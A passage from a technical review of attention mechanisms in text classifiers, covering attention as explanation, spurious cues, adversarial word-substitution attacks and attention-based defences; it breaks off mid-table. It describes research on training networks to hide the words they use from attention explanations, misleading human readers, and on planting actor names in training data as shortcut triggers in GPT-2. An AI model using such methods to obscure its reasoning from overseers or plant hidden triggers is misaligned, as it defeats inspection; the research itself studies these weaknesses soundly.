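Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced such misleading weights on purpose. They chose a set of words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

Here A is the total attention on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.69λ when half the attention goes to these words, and it approaches zero as A does.

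In the first task, the network uses biographies to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, in data altered so that gender predicts the profession. In the second, it identifies a person's gender, and the pronouns define the correct label. The third uses film-review sentences from SST, each with an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence added. In the fourth, the network predicts university admission from reference letters that also list the student's rank and percentile. The table shows the BiLSTM's results in per cent, with λ = 1.

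| Task | Chosen words | Attention on them, before / after | Accuracy, before / after | Accuracy without these words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Gender words | 50.3 / below 0.01 | 96.4 / 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Gender | Pronouns | 96.8 / below 0.000001 | 100 / 100 | 63.3 |
| Sentiment | Film-review sentence | 77.7 / 0.07 | 76.9 / 61.0 | 49.1 |
| Admission | Rank and percentile | 4.9 / below 0.01 | 77.5 / 74.2 | 74.7 |

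On the gender task, the BiLSTM clearly still used the pronouns, because a network without them reached only 63.3% accuracy. On sentiment, hiding the review lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy by 16 points. Pruthi and colleagues call this task the only exception, but the BiLSTM's result on admissions looks like another. Its accuracy there was slightly below that of a network without rank and percentile, so it may have stopped using them. BERT hid the chosen words on all four tasks with little or no loss of accuracy.

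They also traced how the networks kept using the pronouns despite giving them little attention. When they set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already copied the information into neighbouring states. The accuracy of a simpler network without such connections fell to about 50%. That network had relied on making the pronouns' vectors longer. If training cuts a word's weight from 0.99 to 0.01, a vector 99 times as long makes the same contribution to the weighted sum.

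The manipulation also misled people. Three graduate students read biographies with the words highlighted according to the BiLSTM's attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights and 0% when they saw the manipulated ones, although the network used gender in both cases. They still rated the manipulated highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for showing what influenced the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the original.

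These experiments show that low attention on a word does not prove that a network ignores it. They don't show that ordinary training gives little attention to words the network uses. Without the penalty, the BiLSTM gave almost all its attention to the right words on the gender task. The size of a weight is still a poor measure of how much a word matters. Gender words received 50% of the attention in the occupation task, while rank and percentile received 5% in the admissions task, yet leaving out either set lowered accuracy by about 3 points. This comparison is rough because the networks were retrained from scratch without those words and could learn to use other cues.

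### Finding the words that an attack changed

More recently, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested whether attention can locate altered words. Its detector for adversarial texts ranks the words of a text, masks each of the top 20 in turn, and measures how far the text's vector moves. A small BiLSTM then uses these movements and the ranking scores to classify the text as altered or unaltered. Tuck and Verma tested the detector on IMDB, AG News and Yelp, using the pre-trained Transformers RoBERTa and DeBERTa and the attacks TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which changes letters.

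The attention ranking used rollout, which averages the heads in each layer, adds a term for the part of each vector that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. This is meant to trace the mixing back to the original words. The table shows detection accuracy averaged over all 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack.

| Ranking | Average detection accuracy (%) |
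|---|---|
| Random | 77.5 |
| Attention rollout | 79.1 |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 84.6 |
| Gradient | 88.5 |

Ranking words by attention was hardly better than ranking them at random. More than 40% of attention's small lead came from one combination, the DeepWordBug attack against DeBERTa on AG News, where it led by 12 points.

Tuck and Verma also counted how many of the altered words appeared among the top 20. On Yelp with RoBERTa, the gradient ranking's top 20 included over 80% of them when the attack had altered one to six words. The share in the attention ranking's top 20 dropped sharply beyond six altered words and fell below 40% for the most heavily altered texts.

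The 40% figure should be read with the list's length in mind, because a list of 20 words can't include all the altered words if there are more than 20. With 50 altered words, even a perfect ranking would include only 40% of them. Text length matters too, because a random list of 20 words from a text of N words contains 20/N of the altered ones on average, however many there are. The random ranking's share also fell on heavily altered texts, probably because those texts were longer, and this must account for some of attention's decline. But gradients did better on the same texts, so neither limit explains the whole gap.

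The altered words changed the classifier's answer, so a faithful ranking should place many of them near the top. The result is therefore evidence against rollout as a guide to what RoBERTa depends on, but it is much weaker evidence about attention weights in general. Rollout adds up the attention a word receives from every position, while RoBERTa computes the label from a single vector. TextFooler also chooses words by deleting them and checking how the output changes, which probably favours gradients, since Jain and Wallace found that gradients agree with deletion better than attention does. The test covers only texts on which the attack had succeeded, so a ranking that fails on them might still work on ordinary reviews. The result also doesn't apply directly to an attention layer on an LSTM.

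*Contrast-CAT* (2025) also reports that raw attention weights and rollout both do worse than its own method, which ranks words by the network's internal activations. The paper tests this method on five Transformers, including BERT and Llama-2, by removing the words ranked most or least relevant first. The comparison comes from the method's developers, but it doesn't depend on adversarial texts.

Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation and check it by removing the text that gets the most attention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter and tests how a classifier of legal cases responds when the most-attended sentences are removed. But if removal is the final check, attention may be unnecessary. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a similar objection by Bastings and Filippova, who ask why attention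 needs to be faithful when other measures of importance already exist. Without using attention, a researcher can test whether a classifier depends on "Spielberg" by replacing the name in a few hundred reviews and counting how often the label changes.

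## Does attention settle on spurious words?

Attention can settle on spurious words, because ordinary training raises the attention weight of any word that helps to predict the label. In one experiment, researchers planted actors' names in film reviews so that each name went with one label. Some of GPT-2's attention heads focused on the names, and accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when the names appeared in reviews with the opposite label. In another experiment, however, a BiLSTM could predict the label only from "a" and "the", yet these words' share of the attention was barely higher than their share of the text. A spurious word can therefore harm a classifier whether or not it gets a large attention weight.

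### What training rewards

As before, let z = Σ_i a_i v_i be the score of a network with an attention layer, here for the positive label, with attention weights a_i and contributions v_i. Raising the attention score s_i of one word raises its own weight at the rate a_i(1 − a_i) and lowers every other weight a_k at the rate a_i a_k. Multiplying these changes by the contributions and adding them up gives

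∂z/∂s_i = a_i (v_i − z)

Training on a positive review pushes z up, so it raises the attention scores of words that contribute more than the current average z and lowers the scores of those that contribute less. Suppose the review has three words with equal weights: "Spielberg", which is spurious and contributes 2, "wonderful", which is genuine and contributes 1, and "the", which contributes 0. The average is 1. The table shows the gradients and the effect of one training step that changes the attention scores by exactly these amounts.

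| Word | Contribution | Weight | Gradient | New weight | New gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 2 | 0.333 | +0.333 | 0.448 | +0.351 |
| wonderful | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.321 | −0.070 |
| the | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.230 | −0.280 |

"Wonderful" gains no attention at first, because its contribution equals the average. After the step, z is 1.22, so the word's contribution is below average and it starts to lose attention. The name's share of the score rises from 67% to 74%. The formula contains only the contributions, so it cannot distinguish a word that matches the label by accident from one that is a reason for the label. The network can learn that difference only from the data.

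A negative review of a Spielberg film does push the name's attention score down. The usual training objective multiplies each gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label, so mistakes count for more. In the positive review above, p is 0.73 and the upward push on the score is 0.27 × 0.333, or 0.09. In a negative review with contributions of 2 for "Spielberg", −1 for "boring" and 0 for "the", the network wrongly predicts "positive" and the downward push is 0.32. If the contributions stay fixed, one such review cancels 3.6 positive ones, so attention on the name still grows if more than about 78% of the reviews that mention it are positive.

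### Where the contributions come from

The network learns the contributions during the same training. At the start, when the weights are equal, each positive review containing a word raises that word's contribution, and each negative review containing it lowers it. A word that occurs in 30 positive and 3 negative reviews has a surplus of 27, while one that occurs in 10 positive reviews and no negative ones has a surplus of 10. Early training therefore raises the first word's contribution more, although PMI would rank the second word higher.

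*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves that, in a simplified attention model, a single training step moves each word's vector towards the label it occurs with more often, in proportion to the difference, and that attention then learns to select words by these statistics. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) similarly describes a network that first learns from co-occurrence which words go with which label, and only then learns to attend to them. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, also track training updates, using a polarity score and an attention score for each word.

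Some words correlate with a label purely by chance. In an idealised model of how texts arise, *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) puts their expected number at no less than

V (1 − Φ(γ/σ))

where V is the size of the vocabulary, γ is how strongly a word must favour one label to count, σ is the standard deviation of that preference under chance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 20,000 words and a threshold of two standard deviations, we should expect about 455 such words.

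More training texts make σ smaller, so fewer words pass a given threshold. This fits the claim in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (2023) that learning attention without spurious correlations takes large amounts of informative labelled data. But more data alone reduces only the correlations that arise by chance. If critics really like Spielberg's films, a collection ten times as large from the same critics will contain the same pattern. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* gives the example of a model that treats the source name "Amazon" as a sign of praise and fails once most reviews from that source are negative.

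### The hope from image recognition

Some researchers have hoped that attention would instead favour features that are hard to manipulate. Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, reason that robust features correlate most strongly with the label, so attention should give them the largest weights. Their attention module compares each local feature with a summary of the whole image and takes a weighted average of the local features. They added it to networks trained adversarially, with attacked images in place of ordinary ones.

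The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without and then with the attention module. PGD and CW are attacks that adjust the pixels in many small steps.

| Dataset and network | Unaltered images | PGD, 200 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, narrow | 80.79 / 82.43 | 38.64 / 40.72 | 39.98 / 40.31 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 85.41 / 86.48 | 37.20 / 38.89 | 38.71 / 40.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.70 / 53.67 | 19.41 / 20.53 | 18.61 / 19.26 |

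Attention helps in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Part of the gain may come from the change in pooling rather than the attention weights, because Liu and JaJa replaced the network's average pooling to make room for the module. Penalizing differences between the features of clean and attacked images, without any attention, helped the narrow network more and raised its accuracy under PGD to 43.70%.

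For more direct evidence, they ranked 64 local features by how little each changed under attack. The features that changed least received the largest attention weights. However, adversarial training may have produced this pattern. When every training image has been attacked, easily manipulated features no longer predict the label well, so the gradient rule moves attention away from them. By contrast, Agrawal and colleagues' attention modules made an image classifier easier to fool on CIFAR-10.

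The result may also not carry over to text because of how Liu and JaJa define a robust feature. They call a feature robust if it correlates strongly with the label and small changes to the input hardly affect it. A director's name can meet both conditions. It may appear with one label almost every time, and a synonym attack can't change it because names have no synonyms. Attention that favours robust features in this sense would favour the name.

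Even in images, attention doesn't reliably ignore accidental context. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) proposes an attention module to stop backgrounds such as roads from interfering with the recognition of dogs. Networks with this module did better than those without it on images unlike the training images.

### Attention on a word and use of a word

A spurious word with attention weight a_i adds a_i v_i to the score. The network attends to the word and uses it if both factors are large, but makes little use of it if v_i is close to zero, even when a_i is large. A network can also rely on a word that gets little attention, as Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM did with pronouns. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to measure attention and test what happens when the word no longer goes with its usual label.

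Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did both. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences around an actor's name and planted two names in the training set, a "good" actor in positive reviews and a "bad" actor in negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a pre-trained Transformer that reads from left to right, on 24,862 reviews, of which only 0.3% contained a planted name. The test set had about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over four trained networks.

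| Test reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

An actor's name associated with the opposite label lowered accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, GPT-2 misclassified every review with the wrong name. Occasional counterexamples reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When each name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, and only 80% of those had its usual label, the wrong name still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

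To find out how the names affected the label, Eshuijs and colleagues copied the network's internal values from a review with a random name, one component at a time, into its processing of the same review with the bad actor. A few attention heads in the last layers accounted for most of the effect. The most important one gave more attention to the planted name than to random names, and pushed the prediction further when it did. Switching off the heads that affected the label most reduced the average loss from 30 points to 6, and changed GPT-2's accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than one point.

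This is the clearest case of attention on a spurious word that a network uses. Part of the result was inevitable, because GPT-2 computes the label at the last position of the text and can move information between positions only through attention. Some head had to attend to the name for it to affect the label. It is more informative that so few heads accounted for most of the name's effect.

### Reliance without attention

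A BiLSTM's recurrent connections also carry information between words. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a test of whether an attention layer on a BiLSTM finds words that the network must be using. The researchers gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles could predict the label.

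The network classified over 97% of the test reviews correctly, which it could only have done by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. The attention weights barely showed this reliance on articles after ordinary training, whereas Pruthi and colleagues had to add a penalty to keep attention off the words their networks used.

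The gradient formula suggests why. If the recurrent connections copy the cue into every state, all the contributions v_i are close to their average z, so v_i − z is close to zero for every word and training barely shifts attention. Articles are an extreme case, because about one word in 13 is an article, so every word is close to a cue. Attention might settle more readily on a name that occurs only once.

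In a second test, only the articles in one half of the review predicted the label. The articles in the other half were either all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The table gives means and standard deviations over 11 runs, in per cent.

| Half with the predictive articles | Attention on predictive articles | Their share of words | Attention on useless articles | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
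| First | 15.9 ± 25.7 | 4.1 | 5.9 ± 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second | 12.0 ± 8.4 | 3.8 | 12.6 ± 9.3 | 4.1 |

The large standard deviations matter more than the means. In one run, attention went almost entirely to the predictive articles, but this did not happen in other runs with the same design, so we can learn little from a single trained network about whether attention layers settle on a given kind of word. When the predictive articles were in the second half, the useless articles received as much attention as the predictive ones, three times their share of the text. A reader of these weights would have concluded that the network relied on words that couldn't help it, although the states at those positions may have contained information from the useful articles.

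### Searching for spurious words in real reviews

In real datasets, nobody knows in advance which words are spurious. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, used attention to find candidates and then filtered them. They fine-tuned BERT to classify sentiment and recorded how much attention each word received in the last layer from the position BERT uses to compute the label. They multiplied this by the probability of the predicted label, averaged each word's scores over the collection, and subtracted a penalty for rare words.

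The formula probably biases the list. It gives attention a negative sign when BERT predicts "negative", and a later step takes logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers. This may be why the top words for SST-2 are all praise, such as "terrific" and "impeccable".

Wang and colleagues then filtered the words in two steps. First, they ran the same BERT on a second collection and kept words that ranked high on the original collection but low on the new one. They compared SST-2 with Yelp, and Amazon reviews of kitchen products with reviews of electronics. The brand name "Cuisinart", for example, is important only in kitchen reviews, while "great" is important in any review. Second, they replaced each remaining word with synonyms and dropped it from the list if BERT's accuracy hardly changed.

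Three crowd workers judged whether each word determined the sentiment of some sample sentences. If it didn't, the word counted as spurious. The table shows the percentage of spurious words among the top 50.

| Dataset | Attention alone | After comparing collections | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Yelp | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Amazon kitchen | 78 | 100 | 100 |

The "attention alone" column most directly shows where BERT's attention settles. On film reviews, one of the top 50 words was spurious, compared with 39 on kitchen reviews. But the workers judged only whether a word determines sentiment and could not see whether BERT used it. "Utensils" could have received a lot of attention without affecting any label.

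The effect of masking suggests that this happened often. When Wang and colleagues hid the spurious words from the trained BERT, its accuracy on kitchen reviews that contained them went from 99.15% to 99.21%. These reviews come from the same source as the training data, so any spurious words BERT needed should still have helped, and hiding them should have lowered accuracy. Alternatively, BERT may have used the words but had enough genuine cues to classify the reviews correctly without them.

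Retraining BERT with the spurious words masked changed its accuracy on other collections by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. The largest gain, from 71.45% to 72.82%, came from training on kitchen reviews and testing on SST-2. If the test used SST-2's 872 development sentences, as seems likely from the percentages, the retrained model classified about 12 more sentences correctly. The masking also relied on crowd workers' judgements, so even this gain isn't due to attention alone.

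The synonym test also has a weakness, because it assumes that replacing a genuine word with a synonym won't change the prediction. Attacks such as TextFooler succeed because such replacements often do change it, for instance when the synonym is rare. A genuine word can therefore look spurious just because BERT handles its synonyms poorly. This may be one reason why most of the words left on the SST-2 list after the test were not spurious.

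Attention was better at finding spurious words in Pruthi and colleagues' biographies, where gender predicts whether someone is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were gender words, and the top 50 included nine of the twelve words on the researchers' list. BERT evidently used these words, because masking the spurious words at test time lowered its accuracy from 97.5% to 94.8%. Masking them only during training reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but it did so by lowering accuracy from 99.5% to 92.4% for women and slightly for men.

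Wang and colleagues also tried the pipeline with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient of the output along a path from a blank input to the actual text. After all the filters, 34% of the top 50 words on SST-2 were spurious, compared with 32% for attention. On Yelp the figures were 60% and 56%. The differences amount to one or two words, so the pipeline works about as well without attention. The list of top words depends on the penalty for rare words. Across the four penalty settings they tried, the two least similar lists of 50 words had 56% of their words in common.

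*Do Attention Patterns Predict Model Robustness?*, a small coding project by the GitHub account finite-sample (2025), examines whether attention can predict which models will fail. It compares three pre-trained sentiment models on invented sentences such as "This action movie was amazing", in which "amazing" is the genuine cue and "action" the spurious one. The attention ratio is the attention on genuine cues divided by the attention on spurious ones.

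| Training data | Attention ratio | Accuracy, ordinary sentences (%) | Accuracy, coincidence broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.53 | 100 | 85 |
| Twitter | 0.54 | 100 | 56 |
| Reviews | 0.46 | 43 | 37 |

The project reports a correlation of 0.757 between attention and robustness and calls the result preliminary. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and the three rows don't give 0.757, since the correlation between the attention ratio and the last column is 0.94. If we measure robustness by the drop in accuracy instead, the relationship almost disappears, because the reviews model has the worst ratio but the smallest drop. That model already misclassified more than half of the ordinary sentences, so it had little accuracy to lose.

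### Keyword bias and adversarial attacks

Shen, Li and Chen (2022) suggest in *KATG* that many kinds of attack succeed "probably" because of keyword bias, a classifier's tendency to follow statistical links between words and labels instead of the meaning of the text. In their example, "Iphone4s" and "Blackberry" occur mainly in negative Amazon reviews, so a classifier labels a happy review as negative when it mentions both phones.

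Shen and colleagues built a defence on this idea. For each pair of labels, they picked up to 50 nouns that appear much more often with one label than the other and that have little influence on the classifier, according to its gradients. A second network then wrote new training texts with the other label, guided by sentences containing these nouns. After training on such texts, a convolutional network classified an average of 84.5% of adversarial SST-2 sentences correctly. When the guiding sentences were chosen at random, it classified 77.7% correctly, and average clean accuracy on four datasets fell from 89.5% to 87.7%.

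Choosing texts with biased words helps, but this doesn't show that attacks work through keyword bias. The selected nouns are among those that affect the classifier least, so an attacker gains little from them. Shen and colleagues also built the adversarial sentences against the original network and transferred them to the retrained one. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler tends to insert rare words, which a classifier has had little chance to associate with any label. Keyword bias is a better explanation for universal triggers such as Li and colleagues' "quickinfo" than for synonym attacks.

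Shen and colleagues did not measure attention, and the convolutional network in this test has none. Keyword bias therefore doesn't depend on attention. An attention layer could make the bias worse, as in the three-word example, but a network that averages its states could become just as biased by learning a larger contribution for the name. An experiment could plant the same actors' names in the training data of two LSTMs, one with an attention layer and one with average pooling, and compare how much accuracy each loses when the names appear with the opposite label.

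## Does changing how attention is trained or computed improve robustness?

Changing attention can make a classifier harder to fool, but the gain depends heavily on what the attacker can do. Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, masked the words BERT attended to most as it classified product reviews. Only a third of the texts that the TextFooler attack had used to fool the unprotected network also fooled the protected one. But when TextFooler attacked the protected network directly, it succeeded on 53% of the reviews, compared with 48% without the protection. Other methods change how a network learns its attention weights. They raise accuracy on ordinary texts, but there is little evidence of how they perform under attack.

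### Training with disturbed attention scores

In adversarial training, a network learns to classify inputs that the developers have disturbed on purpose. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, disturb the attention scores instead of the text. They use the same kind of BiLSTM with an attention layer as Jain and Wallace, and change the scores s before softmax turns them into weights. At each training step, they compute the gradient g of the network's error L with respect to the scores and move the scores by

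r = ε g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and ε sets the size of the step. This is the direction in which the error rises fastest. The network then learns to minimise

L(s) + λ L(s + r)

with λ = 1, so it has to classify each text correctly with both the original and the disturbed scores. They chose ε on validation data.

In the earlier example, "Spielberg" contributes 2, "wonderful" 1 and "the" 0, all with equal weights. A step with ε = 1 lowers the weight of "Spielberg" from 0.33 to 0.14 and raises the weight of "the" to 0.58, which reduces the review's score from 1 to 0.56.

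A network can learn to withstand such steps by making the words' contributions more alike, so that shifting attention between words changes the output less. It can also widen the gaps between the attention scores. If one word's score is 1 higher than those of two others, the worst step with ε = 1 cuts its weight from 0.58 to 0.29. If its score is 5 higher, the weight falls only from 0.99 to 0.96. Kitada and Iyatomi observed that their training tended to concentrate attention on a few words, which suggests wider gaps. This could hurt robustness to word-replacement attacks, because changing a heavily weighted word has a larger effect on the classifier's output.

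They also tried an "interpretable" version, which builds the disturbance from the differences between each word's score and the others'. The table shows F1 scores in per cent on unaltered texts.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random noise on scores | Adversarial | Adversarial, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.27 | 81.90 | 81.72 | 82.20 |
| IMDB | 88.77 | 89.79 | 90.00 | 90.21 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 95.05 | 96.09 | 96.69 | 96.58 |
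| AG News | 95.27 | 96.08 | 96.12 | 96.19 |

The interpretable version gains 2.9 points on SST and only 0.9 on AG News, where there was less room to improve. But random noise on the scores produces 68% to 90% of these gains, so most of the benefit doesn't come from choosing the worst direction. Likewise, on a question-answering task that requires two facts from a story, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 85.4%, but random noise alone raised it to 80.6%.

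Adversarial training makes attention agree better with gradients. On SST, the interpretable version raised their correlation from 0.652 to 0.876, while random noise lowered it to 0.531. These are Pearson correlations, so they aren't comparable with Jain and Wallace's τ values. Kitada and Iyatomi call the method robust because accuracy hardly changed when they increased ε. This shows that training is not very sensitive to ε, but they did not test the trained classifier on attacked text, such as sentences with swapped synonyms.

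### Adding unlabelled text

The worst direction depends on the correct label, so this method needs labelled texts. *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) removes that requirement. Kitada and Iyatomi look for the step of length ε that most changes the network's own prediction, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. Computing this divergence requires no labels, and they train the network to keep it small. For SST, IMDB and AG News, they added unlabelled sentences from a large general collection. For three tasks with pairs of texts, they removed the labels from half of the training data.

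| Dataset | Ordinary training | Disturbed word vectors, with unlabelled text | Disturbed attention, with unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.27 | 83.04 | 83.18 |
| IMDB | 88.77 | 92.21 | 92.48 |
| AG News | 95.27 | 96.23 | 96.35 |
| CNN questions | 56.25 | 63.74 | 64.93 |
| SNLI | 73.52 | 77.38 | 77.87 |
| MultiNLI | 56.59 | 60.43 | 61.07 |

The scores are again for unaltered texts. Disturbing the word vectors produces 86% to 96% of the gain, so attention adds at most 1.2 points. Unlabelled text seems to account for much of the rest, since scores on SST and IMDB kept rising until there was about seven times as much unlabelled text as labelled text.

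Kitada and Iyatomi equate better robustness with "improved prediction performance", and they again attacked no text. Attention did agree more closely with the passages that people had marked as reasons for a film review's label, which makes it a more plausible explanation but not necessarily a more faithful one. The evidence from gradients is also uncertain, because their table gives a correlation of 0.852 on SST for ordinary training, while the earlier paper gives 0.652. The higher figure equals the one for adversarial training, so if it is right, the basic version of that method did not improve the correlation on SST.

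*SEAT* (2022), which proposes a rival way of stabilising attention, tests these methods on texts with two or three perturbed words. With two, the interpretable version's F1 score on SST was 0.915, compared with 0.907 for the basic version and 0.893 for random noise. On hate-speech detection, random noise did best with 0.554, ahead of the interpretable version with 0.512 and the basic version with 0.510. However, every figure for these three methods is the same for two words as for three. A third changed word should have had some effect, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other, which weakens the evidence that the benefit depends on the dataset.

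### Hiding connections during training

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, apply a similar idea to the self-attention in pre-trained Transformers. They add a small component to each layer that selects pairs of words to disconnect. It adds −∞ to their attention scores, so softmax gives these connections a weight of zero and distributes their share among the other words. The component learns to maximise

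D − τM

where D is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the disconnections, M is the number of disconnected pairs, and τ is 0.3 during fine-tuning. (The published formula has a plus sign, but the explanation that the component should disconnect as few pairs as possible requires a minus.) Meanwhile, the classifier learns to predict the right label and to keep D small. Because the two have opposite aims for D, reversing the sign of the gradient between them lets a single backward pass train both.

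In the SST-2 phrase "a smile on your face", the component cut the connection from "on" to "smile" in BERT's first layer, and "on" then attended strongly to "your". "Smile" is enough to identify the sentiment, so an ordinary classifier can ignore the rest. With the connection cut, BERT has to learn from weaker cues. This should help most in texts with other cues, because a short sentence with only one leaves BERT no others to use.

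The gains on ordinary test sets were consistent but small. BERT's accuracy rose from 93.2% to 94.1% on SST-2 and from 84.1% to 85.0% on MultiNLI, and its average over seven tasks rose by 1.2 points. RoBERTa's average rose by 1.3. Wu and colleagues also continued BERT's pre-training for 20,000 steps with and without the method. The average rose by 1.1 points with it and 0.1 without it, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

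Wu and colleagues tested robustness on three fixed collections of difficult examples. ANLI contains entailment questions that people wrote to mislead earlier models, PAWS-QQP contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, and HellaSwag contains texts for which the model must choose the most plausible continuation. They report that the method improves both robustness and ordinary accuracy. But a fixed collection can't adapt to the network under test, so it is closer to a transferred attack than to TextFooler. Good results on PAWS-QQP also wouldn't show whether BERT still recognises positive sentiment after a synonym swap.

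### Target weights from noise

*Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* describes a way to tell the network directly where to attend. The researchers first train a classifier as usual and freeze it. They then add random noise to all the word vectors of a text at once, and adjust the noise level σ_i of each word to minimise

‖h′ − h‖² + ‖y′ − y‖² − λ Σ_i log σ_i

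Here h is the vector of the whole text and y is the prediction, and h′ and y′ are their values when noise is added. The last term rewards noise, so σ_i grows until the noise disturbs the result. A word counts as important if a little noise in it changes the result. Each word's target weight is the softmax of 1 − σ_i/σ_max, where σ_max is the highest noise level in the text. The researchers then retrain the classifier with a penalty for attention weights that differ from the targets.

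For three words with noise levels of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the target weights are 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48. Because softmax receives only values between 0 and 1, the highest target is at most 2.72 times the lowest. In a six-word review, no word's target can exceed 0.35, whereas Hsieh and colleagues' LSTM gave "enjoyed" a weight of 0.528. The method may help partly by spreading attention more evenly, which could make a classifier less sensitive to one changed word. Training with equal targets for all words would show how much the noise measurements add.

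The table shows average accuracy in per cent over seven datasets of unaltered texts.

| Model | Ordinary training | With target weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with attention layer | 82.20 | 83.65 | 1.45 |
| BERT, small | 88.53 | 89.92 | 1.39 |
| BERT, base | 91.71 | 92.55 | 0.84 |
| DeBERTa, base | 91.82 | 92.43 | 0.61 |
| ELECTRA, base | 93.44 | 94.06 | 0.62 |

For the BiLSTM, the gain ranges from 0.7 points on two datasets of short texts to 2.3 on SST-2. It is 3 to 4 points for an older attention network that judges sentiment towards one aspect of a product or restaurant. The datasets for that task have only 2,300 to 6,200 training texts, and the researchers suggest that attention needs guidance most when data are scarce or the network is small.

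They describe the result as more robust, but they too report only accuracy on ordinary texts. The method also can't be expected to remove a classifier's reliance on spurious words, because it makes attention follow whatever the network uses. Their motivating example is a sentiment classifier that labels texts positive whenever they mention "James Bond", because someone had added 50 such examples to its training data. That classifier would tolerate little noise on the name, so the method would treat the name as important and raise its target weight.

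### Masking the most-attended words

Dynamic attention needs no new training. Shen and colleagues change the attention computation while the classifier is in use, mainly in a 24-layer version of BERT:

1. In each layer, they add up the attention that every token receives from all tokens and heads.
2. They rank the tokens by this sum, leaving out special tokens such as the one from which BERT computes the label.
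3. They draw a random number m between 10% and 20% of the text length, separately for each layer and each run.
4. They multiply all attention on the top m tokens by a factor β, which is 0 for fine-tuned BERT, so the other tokens receive nothing from these m.

The remaining weights are unchanged, so they no longer sum to one. A masked token also keeps its own vector, because each layer adds its output to its input.

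The method is based on the idea that attacks draw attention to the wrong words. To test this, Shen and colleagues joined the five most-attended tokens from each of the last six layers into a string and ran the classifier on it. The classifier's confidence differed between the strings from the original and adversarial texts by an average of 0.37 for Amazon reviews and 0.53 for tweets classified as toxic or harmless. Masking a random 10% of the tokens in the original texts' strings instead changed confidence by 0.19 for the reviews and 0.01 for the tweets. They conclude that the most-attended tokens in adversarial texts are mostly irrelevant to the task.

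But the strings may differ even if attention has not moved. One attack changed "Great" to "Grande" and "love" to "iike" in a review. If BERT attended to the same two positions before and after the attack, the string would still lose both words of praise. Similarly, when "jammed" replaced "enjoyed" in a test by Hsieh and colleagues, BERT gave it almost the same weight. It would be fairer to take the tokens from the same positions in both texts.

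### Putting the original attention back

In a more direct experiment, Shen and colleagues ran adversarial texts through the network with the attention weights of the original texts in every layer. All the adversarial texts had previously fooled the network, and their tokens matched the originals' one to one. Fine-tuned BERT now classified 87% to 91% of them correctly, depending on the attack. The figures were 76% to 83% with prefix-tuning, which trains only a few additional vectors in each layer, and 94% to 100% with prompt-tuning, which trains additional vectors only at the input.

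The experiment changes the attention but leaves the altered words in place, so it is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. It suggests that most of these attacks need the shift in attention to succeed. This is surprising because, under the formulas discussed earlier, the new word's content may matter far more than the change in weights. But those formulas describe a single layer, and small shifts may add up over 24 layers.

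Adversarial texts are also fragile, so many other changes to the network would have led it to classify some of them correctly. For fine-tuned BERT, the table shows the percentage of adversarial texts classified correctly with the restored weights and with three such changes. Dropout here switches off a random 10% of the network's internal values during use. The last column is for another network trained on the same data.

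| Attack | Original attention restored | Dynamic attention | Dropout | Another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 87.0 | 61.6 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
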